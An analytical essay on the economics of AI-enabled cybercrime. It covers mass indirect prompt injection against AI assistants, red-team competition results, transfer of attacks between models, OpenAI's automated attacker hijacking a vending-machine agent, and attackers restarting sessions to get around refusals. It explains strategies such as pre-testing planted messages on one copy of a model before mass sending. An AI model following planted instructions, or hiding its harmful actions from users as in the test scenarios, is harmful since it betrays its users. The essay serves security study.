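The officials attributed the change to speed, persistence and low cost, and said the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents search more thoroughly than people working without them and learn from their failures immediately. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might not be.

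Some of these attackers provide very little guidance. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Johnson reports that CrowdStrike's Eric Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina at the hacker conference CYBERWARCON in November. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. This is good evidence that an agent can replace hours of skilled labour, at least against poorly defended systems. But even a cheap break-in has to lead to something the attacker can sell or demand payment for, so Johnson goes further than the evidence in concluding that attackers no longer face meaningful financial limits when they choose targets.

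The rise seems to be recent. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). This is compatible with the NCSC's warning three weeks later, because attacks can increase markedly without keeping pace with the number of newly found flaws, particularly if attackers use old ones.

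Japan's official figures show the increase. Businesses there reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal information in the first half of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day in October, up from 10 a day in September. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. But the totals include all unauthorised access, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Businesses can also report break-ins some time after they happen.

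None of this shows that criminals are hijacking assistants at scale. In the attacks that the NCSC and CrowdStrike described, the attackers ran the agents themselves and broke in through ordinary weaknesses in internet-connected systems. An organisation that had never used an AI assistant would have been just as exposed. The attacks are evidence that software can do an attacker's skilled work, but not that one planted message works on many assistants.

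Cheap agents may be a reason to expect less hijacking in the near term. A criminal who can already run one against known weaknesses, watch its progress and try again has little need for a method that offers less control. Hijacking becomes more attractive if organisations repair those weaknesses, or if the data criminals want is mainly in accounts that assistants can open.

### When failures are cheap

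The lack of control is a serious disadvantage. An attacker who runs an agent can see where it got stuck and correct it. According to Johnson, Loui also said at CYBERWARCON that attackers can simply start a new session when an older model refuses, and that this works well enough for many of them. An attacker who messages somebody else's assistant usually sees only whether data arrives. If none does, a spam filter may have stopped the message, the user may never have asked about the right subject, the model may have refused, or there may have been nothing worth taking.

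The usual reply is that failures cost the attacker almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues make this argument about unreliable models in general: if 10 percent of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attack loses only 10 percent of its value. A thief can accept a failure rate that would make a commercial product impossible to sell. In the example with a million recipients, each failure costs two cents, so the 99 failures that accompany each success add only $1.98 to its cost. The attacker doesn't need to know why a particular assistant failed if enough others succeed.

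This works less well when the results are noisy. An assistant that sends back nothing adds no further cost, but the attacker has to pay for the time spent identifying false or worthless findings. Suppose a worker earns $15 an hour and takes one minute to check each finding, at a cost of 25 cents. If 95 percent of the findings are correct, as with the Enron passwords, each genuine one costs 26 cents to confirm. If only 12 in 210 are correct, as with the financial images, each costs about $4.38. Secrets suitable for blackmail would probably take longer than a minute to check, and acting on an invented one would waste even more time. Herley's scammers had the same problem with false leads. Dealing with them brings back some of the labour that the assistant was supposed to remove.

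A hijacked assistant also leaves evidence where the attacker can't delete it. Most assistants run on their vendor's servers, so the vendor can record the planted message, the files the assistant opened and the address it sent them to. Attackers can avoid this by running their own agents. Raz and colleagues used only open models, partly because commercial providers block ransomware-related requests and suspend the accounts that make them. Carlini and colleagues note that providers can watch for misuse only on models they host.

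Here too, a single failure barely hurts the attacker, because the vendor's records lead to the victim's account and that is the one suspended. But all the messages in a mass attack depend on the same flaw, and any one of them might lead the vendor to find and repair it. Suppose each message has a one in 100,000 chance of alerting the vendor. After 100,000 messages, the chance that at least one has done so is 63 percent. If the vendor then stops the attack, the $10,000 of preparation is spread over only 100,000 recipients, and the cost per theft rises from $2 to $11.

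That is still much less than $50 of labour, and the attacker might have longer than this. Microsoft took at least four months to fix EchoLeak, although it was responding to a private report rather than an attack in progress. But if a vendor noticed and stopped the attack after 1,000 messages, each theft would cost about $1,000, far more than the labour saved.

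## How often one message works, and on how many assistants

In the example of a million recipients, preparation and sending would cost four cents per theft if the planted message worked on half of them, $2 if it worked on 1 percent, and $200 if it worked on one in 10,000. Published success rates vary widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026, they range from 0.05 percent to 52 percent, mostly because the tests counted different things.

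### Four ways to count success

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal. In practice, people use the term for at least four quantities:

- The rate per attempt is the share of all tries that work, including early drafts that the attacker throws away.
- The rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one try works, however many tries that takes.
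- The transfer rate is the share of attacks that worked on one model and also work on another.
- The rate per victim is the share of real people targeted whose assistants carry out the theft.

The rates per attempt and per scenario mainly affect the cost of preparation. An attacker who writes 200 drafts to get one that works has a success rate of 0.5 percent, but doesn't have to send the other 199 to anyone. Once a message is ready, the attacker's income depends on how often it works on other people's assistants.

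### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

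By this formula, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly get through, even against a model that resists 99.5 percent of attempts. In real tests, the success rate rises more slowly. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative success rate had reached 78.6 percent. The formula would give 79 percent after only eight attempts and nearly 100 percent after 200.

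The formula fails here because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 10 percent per attempt across ten scenarios. If the rate is 10 percent in every scenario, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at each should succeed at least once in about nine of them. If the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other nine, the attacker succeeds in only one, however many attempts they make.

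Any variation in difficulty between scenarios has this effect. The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its graph curves upwards. Its average over easy and hard scenarios is therefore higher than its value at the average p. This means that a calculation from the average rate gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, unless the attacker learns from failed attempts and improves.

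With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. This rate and the one without safeguards would both fit a test of only 14 scenarios, in which the attacks succeeded in eight with safeguards and 11 without. If so, one more or one fewer success would change either rate by about seven percentage points.

### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the public evidence on success rates comes from a competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

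The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the assistant used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or health care, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began with a harmless request from a user. The participant could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. The assistant then read that text and responded. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant's goal was to make the assistant hide a contract deadline.

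An attack generally counted as a success only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a second automated judge scored the reply out of ten. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

Participants succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Their success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent of about 19,600 attempts, and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of about 12,000. On average, a success took about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Opus 4.5. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of these results. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

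The figures for Opus 4.5 also test the formula. Participants made 12,000 attempts against it, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, they should have beaten the model in roughly 30 of the 37 scenarios, more than twice as many as they did. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap, but in many scenarios Opus 4.5 was probably much harder to beat than its average rate suggests. A scenario in which nothing works is a much bigger obstacle for a mass attacker than one in which success takes 200 drafts.

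The participants did not seem to run out of ideas. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so later successes took about as many attempts as earlier ones. A few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its safety more than its general ability does.

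### Why real rates could be lower or higher

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates upper bounds because participants knew much that a criminal would usually have to find out or guess. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, including which tools the assistant had used, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran without the extended reasoning that many products use. In a later test, Kimi K2 resisted attacks somewhat better with reasoning than without it.

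The bound applies only to what the competition measured, though. The assistant gave a single response, so participants could not manipulate it gradually over several exchanges. They also had to submit an attempt for it to be judged, and any they didn't submit counted as a failure. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8 percent succeeded. When unsubmitted attempts are included, the success rate falls to 3.2 percent.

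The published rates are also lower because an attack counted as a success only if the assistant's reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but its reply hid the action in only about half of those. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its reply hid it only 24 percent of the time. A data thief may not need to hide the attack, because the data is already gone by the time the user reads the reply, so the relevant rate for that thief could be two to four times the published one. But users who notice a theft can report it, and the vendor may then stop the campaign sooner.

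The competition's prize pool was $40,000, or about $4.60 per success, but this is a poor guide to what a working attack would cost on a criminal market. The pool was fixed, so twice as many successes would have halved the figure even if each was just as hard to produce. The organisers supplied the models and test environments, and many participants probably came for practice or reputation as well as money. If each attempt took one minute of work at $15 an hour, the labour would have been worth about $68,000, well over the prize pool. A message that fooled one simulated assistant once is also worth much less to a criminal than one that works on thousands of real ones.

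### Using a finished message again

To test how well successful attacks carry over to other models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models and two others, choosing up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

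The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

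Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, worked on each of the others about half the time or more, while attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. An attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible therefore has good reason to practise on the strongest model. At 25 cents per attempt, the 200 attempts needed for one success against Opus 4.5 would cost $50, compared with $3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either sum is negligible per recipient if the message goes to a million people. However, the evidence that attacks on the strongest model carry over to others comes from only 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, and a few talented participants may have written most of them.

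The overall figure of 2.5 percent for Opus 4.5 also somewhat overstates how well attacks transfer from other models, because it includes attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 itself. Of the about 67 successes, at least 22 were probably these attacks working a second time. Without them, the transfer rate would be at most about 1.7 percent.

Even on the same model, a successful attack often failed when the researchers repeated it. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same text can lead to different actions. An attacker who stops testing after one success may have been lucky, and will probably find that the message works less often on other people's assistants than that first success suggests. Testing it a few dozen more times would show how reliable it is and cost little.

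The transfer test changed the model but kept the scenario the same, whereas real victims also have different files, tools and requests. The best evidence that a message can work despite such differences is a group of 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The wording needed only small changes between scenarios. This is still far from one unchanged message working on everyone, but a program could easily make such changes if it knew what each victim's assistant was doing.

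### An AI system that searches for attacks

The participants in the Gray Swan competition wrote their attacks largely by trial and error, which a model can also do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find attacks before criminals do. GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models and earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned a reward when they resisted the attack and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

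OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in its own copy of the Gray Swan environment, on scenarios that differed from those in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. These rates are per scenario, so they depend heavily on the number of attempts. If people had made 100 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 13 percent of them, 1,000 attempts would raise that to 75 percent, assuming the attempts were independent. An automated attacker could therefore do far better than people just by trying more often.

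In another test, OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then used the attack it had developed on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

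This is a single case, and OpenAI had a simulation that closely matched the real system. But it shows how an attacker could avoid two of the disadvantages of hijacking other people's assistants. An attacker who practises in private can see why an attack fails and correct it, and the assistant's vendor never sees the failed drafts. If the assistant is popular, the attacker might not need a simulation, since anyone who can open an account can practise on the real product, although the vendor might then notice.

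Criminals don't have GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it separate from its public models. Training it took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs after a model's initial training. An ordinary model can also search for attacks, but less well. In OpenAI's tests on ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did and used less text.

### Newer models

After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, the model failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent for indirect attacks on the model, about 75 times the direct rate. It notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

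The next generation resisted attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, an 18-fold drop. Other models of the same generation may be weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a success rate of 2.87 percent against GPT-6 Sol, and mentions that OpenAI's testers also found injections that copy themselves.

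Gray Swan's outside test showed a smaller improvement. It used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. This chance was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a threefold drop. OpenAI had used a version of its GPT-Red method to train GPT-6 Astra, so the model may have improved more against that kind of attack than against attacks people devise. Differences in what the two tests measure explain little of the gap between their results. If all scenarios were equally hard, the Gray Swan results would imply success rates per attempt of about 2.1 and 0.6 percent, still only a 3.5-fold drop.

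The 8.5 percent rates for GPT-6 Astra and for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier competition measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5 percent of single attempts, most of them drafts. GPT-6 Astra's rate is the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts with attacks that Gray Swan had selected.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct attacks | Attempts | 0.05% |
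| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, planted message board | Test runs | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, planted message board | Test runs | 0% |

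In the message-board test, an agent with a web-browsing task found messages on a simulated board encouraging it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 percent figure is a poor guide to everyday use. The result does show that a model that resists 96 percent of one set of planted instructions can follow another set about half the time.

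Anthropic's models have also improved. Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41 percent for attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, against 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker adapted its approach and had 200 attempts per scenario. Yet VentureBeat reported a rate of zero for the still older Opus 4.6 in a coding test with the same number of attempts. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic made the test harder than that its newer models became easier to fool. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released together with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

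If no attack in a test succeeds, the attacks may just have been too weak. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such failures, but a single working attack is enough to show that the model isn't immune.

Lower success rates per attempt help less against mass attacks than they seem to. At 3.77 percent, an attacker needs about 27 attempts for one success, and at 0.21 percent about 476. If an attempt costs 25 cents, the price of a first success rises from about $7 to $119, which is trivial for someone planning to send a million messages. The lower rate protects people mainly if no attack works in some scenarios, or if the attacks that still work are less reliable when reused.

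### From test scenarios to real victims

All of these tests begin when the assistant reads the planted text. In a real campaign, the message first has to get past spam filters and then, as with EchoLeak, the victim's assistant has to retrieve it. The rate per victim is therefore a product of several shares:

rate per victim = delivered × read by the assistant × followed × data sent out.

Each share counts only the cases that got through the previous stage. Suppose half of the messages arrive, an assistant reads one in ten of those, half of the assistants that read the message follow its instructions, and four in five of those can send the data out. The message then works on 2 percent of the people who were sent it. A model developer's tests measure only the third share, the 50 percent of assistants that follow the instructions after reading them. The other three depend on the product and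 its users.

The chance that an assistant follows planted text also depends on what its owner uses it for. Opus 4.6 followed the text in none of the coding attempts, but in 17.8 percent of first attempts when it operated a graphical interface. In the Gray Swan competition, the average attack success rate across models was 4.8 percent for assistants using tools, 3.1 percent for those operating a computer and 2.5 percent for those writing software. Someone who lets an assistant use a browser may therefore be at much greater risk than someone who uses the same model only for programming.

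Two campaigns with the same success rate could also earn very different amounts, because some victims have more to lose than others. A message that works on 2 percent of recipients might work mostly on people with little worth stealing, or it might work best on company accounts whose assistants can open thousands of shared files.

### When many assistants share a model

The formula for repeated attempts is least reliable when an attacker sends one message to many people who use the same assistant, because the message will probably have the same result on every copy of the model. Correlated failure means that many assistants fail on the same message because they share a model or design.

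Suppose a message goes to the AI assistants of 10,000 people and succeeds 1 percent of the time on average. If the assistants fail independently, each campaign will have about 100 victims. If they all react identically, 99 campaigns out of 100 will have no victims and one will have 10,000. The average is 100 victims in both cases. With identical reactions, the chance of at least one victim is only 1 percent, but the formula for independent attempts would put it near 100 percent.

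Most real cases should fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two assistants, where 0 means that their failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. For n assistants with an average success rate of p, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number of victims typically lies from its average, is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] ).

| Correlation | Average number of victims | Standard deviation |
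|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 704 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

Even a weak correlation makes the outcome very hard to predict, so a year without a large theft would be poor evidence that large thefts are unlikely.

Repeated runs in the Gray Swan study suggest a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two runs of the same message in the same scenario. A typical attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5 percent chance of success, but an attack that had already worked on it once had at least a 50 percent chance of working again. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, which would have favoured reliable attacks and raised the estimate. Real users' assistants also work on different tasks with different files, so the correlation between them is probably lower.

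An attacker can exploit correlated failure by testing messages first. If assistants react alike, the attacker can try 100 messages on one copy and send out only the one that works. This turns a 1 percent success rate into a much higher one, for a slightly higher fixed cost. Testing wouldn't help if failures were independent, because a message that worked on one assistant would still have only a 1 percent chance of working on the next.

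Security specialists made a similar argument about ordinary software long before AI assistants existed. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms could attack them all at once. They called this a monoculture, after crops so uniform that one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Each buyer had good reasons to choose the system everyone else used, but together those choices created a danger that no single buyer was held responsible for. Geer and his co-authors recommended using a greater variety of systems.

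Critics replied that variety also creates problems, because an organisation with five systems has five sets of flaws to deal with. If it uses only one, it can learn to configure that system well and repair it everywhere at once. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual warning about monoculture was too simple. They favoured keeping a common system but automatically varying its copies, so that an attack built for one copy would fail on others.

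The transfer results partly support both sides. A variety of assistants helps against attacks developed on weak models, as none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. It helps much less against attacks that beat Opus 4.5, which worked in 44 to 81 percent of tries on every other model. Moving half of all users from the strongest model to weaker ones would therefore protect few of them from the best attacks and expose them to many that are easier to develop. A vendor can also fix a shared assistant for all its users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

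The randomness in a model's output already makes its copies behave a little differently, in the way Birman and Schneider wanted. If a message works half of the time, this randomness may protect about half of the people who receive it. That would matter little to a mass attacker, because losing half of the victims only doubles the cost of each theft, from two cents to four in the example of a million recipients.

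## Turning stolen access into money

Even a message that works on half of its recipients gets the attacker only files and passwords. The attacker still has to cash out by turning these into money, and keeping stolen money is harder than moving it because banks can reverse transfers and police can trace them. In the formula for the cost of a theft, cashing out has the same cost, k, for every victim, but that cost may rise if one attacker with thousands of victims needs a lot of scarce help at once.

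### Why stolen bank passwords sell for so little

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that it is very hard to empty a bank account with a stolen password. A US rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from electronic fraud to $50, and most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to somebody the bank couldn't trace, any dishonest customer could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can therefore afford their guarantee only if they can reverse the transfers that a password allows.

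Thieves recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. Many mules think they have found a job working from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief.

| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
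|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The bank can't reverse the second transfer because the mule authorized it. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, and if the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

Most money mules handle only one transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 of them. Stolen logins are much easier to get. Researchers who watched one botnet for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank logins, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

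An attacker with 10,000 stolen bank logins and 50 money mules receives $405,000 if each mule forwards $8,100. Stealing another 10,000 logins would let the attacker choose richer accounts but would not add any transfers. When mules are this scarce, making logins cheaper to steal increases the number stolen far more than it increases the attacker's income.

Prices at the time fit this explanation. One study found logins for accounts holding $10 million offered for $500. Symantec found accounts worth an estimated $5.3 billion offered for $163 million, or about three cents per dollar. Somebody who could easily withdraw the money would not sell at such prices. But these were asking prices. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of anyone seeing a sale go through, and many of the sellers may have had nothing to sell.

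A thief who tries to steal $10,000 unnoticed in transfers of $10 needs all 1,000 transfers to escape detection. For even a 50 percent chance of success, the risk of detection must be below 0.07 percent per transfer.

The argument is weaker for companies, which Regulation E doesn't protect. Krebs objected that small and medium-sized businesses were the main victims, as jabenninghoff (2012) reports in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. Florêncio and Herley accept that such businesses are better targets, but there are far fewer of them. Banks also blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million involved in five thefts that Krebs had described.

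### The banks behind spam

A spammer who sells goods needs a bank that accepts card payments, but doesn't need mules, because customers pay willingly. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010. Most of the online shops they studied belonged to sales programmes, which supplied the website, took the payments and paid spammers a commission. They identified 45 programmes and brands selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

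The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 resulted in a completed payment, and 49 of the paid orders arrived. Card records showed which bank had handled the seller's side of each transaction, and the 76 authorised purchases led to only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each one. This figure assumes that all shops in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

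Spammers could cheaply replace almost everything except their merchant accounts. A web address cost as little as a dollar and a rented server about $30 a month. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and payment companies held back some of a seller's money in case of problems. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases could update the blacklist faster than spammers could open new accounts.

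The 95 percent figure comes from a trade in pills and watches, so it doesn't apply directly to stolen data. But here too, the attackers had many ways to reach people and very few ways to get paid.

### WannaCry's income per computer

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers in May 2017. It avoided both mules and merchant banks by demanding bitcoin, a digital currency whose payments no bank can reverse. The ransom was $300, rising to $600 for victims who delayed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#WannaCry Profits Finally Hit $100,000*, Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries within two days, and some estimates were closer to 300,000.

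Only 338 victims paid, as Davis reports in *WannaCry hackers cash out $143,000 in ransom money*. The sum in the title works out as follows:

$143,000 / 300,000 computers = about $0.48 per computer.

With 200,000 infected computers, the take would be about $0.72 per computer. Roughly one victim in 600 to 900 paid. Infosecurity Magazine suggested that people were following official advice not to pay, and that some had trouble obtaining bitcoin. The attackers also left the money untouched for 12 weeks. Quartz, which was tracking the money with a program, noted that few people had expected the attackers ever to move it, because police around the world were surely watching.

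In the running example, a planted message works on 10,000 assistants at a cost of $2 each, or $20,000 in total. At 48 cents per victim, the attacker would get back less than $5,000. To break even with $300 ransoms, the attacker would need one victim in 150 to pay, about six times the share of WannaCry victims who paid. This estimate leaves out the cost of dealing with the victims.

WannaCry is probably near the low end of what a mass attack can earn. IBTimes UK's *WannaCry hackers empty out ransom accounts making away with over $140,000* notes that many people attribute it to North Korean hackers, so profit may not have been the only aim. It also demanded the same sum from everybody, whereas an attacker could tailor each demand if the victims' AI assistants had read their files. Still, the attack reached hundreds of thousands of computers and earned less than many gangs now get from one company.

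### What cryptocurrency changed

Ransomware has since become a much larger business. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, is based on reports that financial institutions must file with the office. The reports cover 4,194 incidents over three years and more than $2.1 billion in payments, nearly as much as in the previous nine years combined. Bitcoin accounted for 97 percent of the reported transactions. The totals include some attempted payments and leave out anything unreported.

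Criminals can also steal cryptocurrency directly, without persuading anybody to pay. Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025) cites figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, about 59 percent of it for North Korea. The total is about four times what ransomware earned, but direct theft works only on people and companies that own cryptocurrency.

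Attackers still need to launder the proceeds, but laundering has become easier to buy. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, about 20 times the year's known ransom payments. These networks used nearly 1,800 digital wallets that year, up from a handful a few years earlier. The shortage of money mules is therefore probably no longer the main limit for attackers who receive cryptocurrency. It still limits those who steal from ordinary bank accounts, where most victims of a mass attack would have their money.

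### Selling silence to the victim

Attackers don't need to find a buyer for stolen files if the victim will pay to keep them private. Extortion has been moving in this direction. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* reports that attackers encrypted files in 78 percent of extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90 percent or more in earlier years. This matters for hijacked assistants because an attacker who uses one to steal files can extort the victim without encrypting anything.

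The closest precedent for a mass data theft is the work of a gang called CL0P, which buys an exploit for a widely used business program and copies files from as many organisations as it can before anyone notices. In 2021, it used an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars to steal data from more than 100 users of Accellion's file-transfer software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of the victims paid, which probably brought in tens of millions of dollars. Coveware, which helps victims of extortion, thinks many paid because they couldn't tell what the thieves had taken and wanted the problem to go away.

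By the second quarter of 2026, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it, a historic low according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

Victims have good reason to refuse to pay, because they can't check whether a thief has deleted the data. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept files it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue and reportedly received a ransom. A second criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware also finds that companies have grown tired of mass thefts in which the same customer data may leak more than once a year. If hijacked assistants made theft even cheaper, several thieves might hold the same mailbox, and paying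 one of them would do little to keep its contents private.

A few victims do pay a great deal. In that quarter, the average payment in Coveware's cases rose 176 percent to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. Much of the difference came from Silent Ransom, a gang that stole confidential records from well-known law firms. Its members phoned employees, posing as IT staff, and some walked into offices to get at the computers. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that such groups study the profiles on law firms' websites before they call.

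This is a targeted attack in Herley's sense, and the labour is profitable because each victim has so much to lose. A hijacked assistant could do some of the work, such as finding the most damaging documents, but somebody would still have to convince the firm to pay.

### Payments and prices in 2025 and 2026

If cash-out limits income, more attacks should lower both the price of stolen access and the income from each attack. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) found both declines.

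| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms in reports to FinCEN | $1.1 billion (2023) | $734 million (2024) |
| Ransoms traced by Chainalysis | $892 million (2024) | $820 million (2025) |
| Median ransom traced by Chainalysis | $12,738 (2024) | $59,556 (2025) |
| Average price of access to one victim | $1,427 (early 2023) | $439 (early 2026) |

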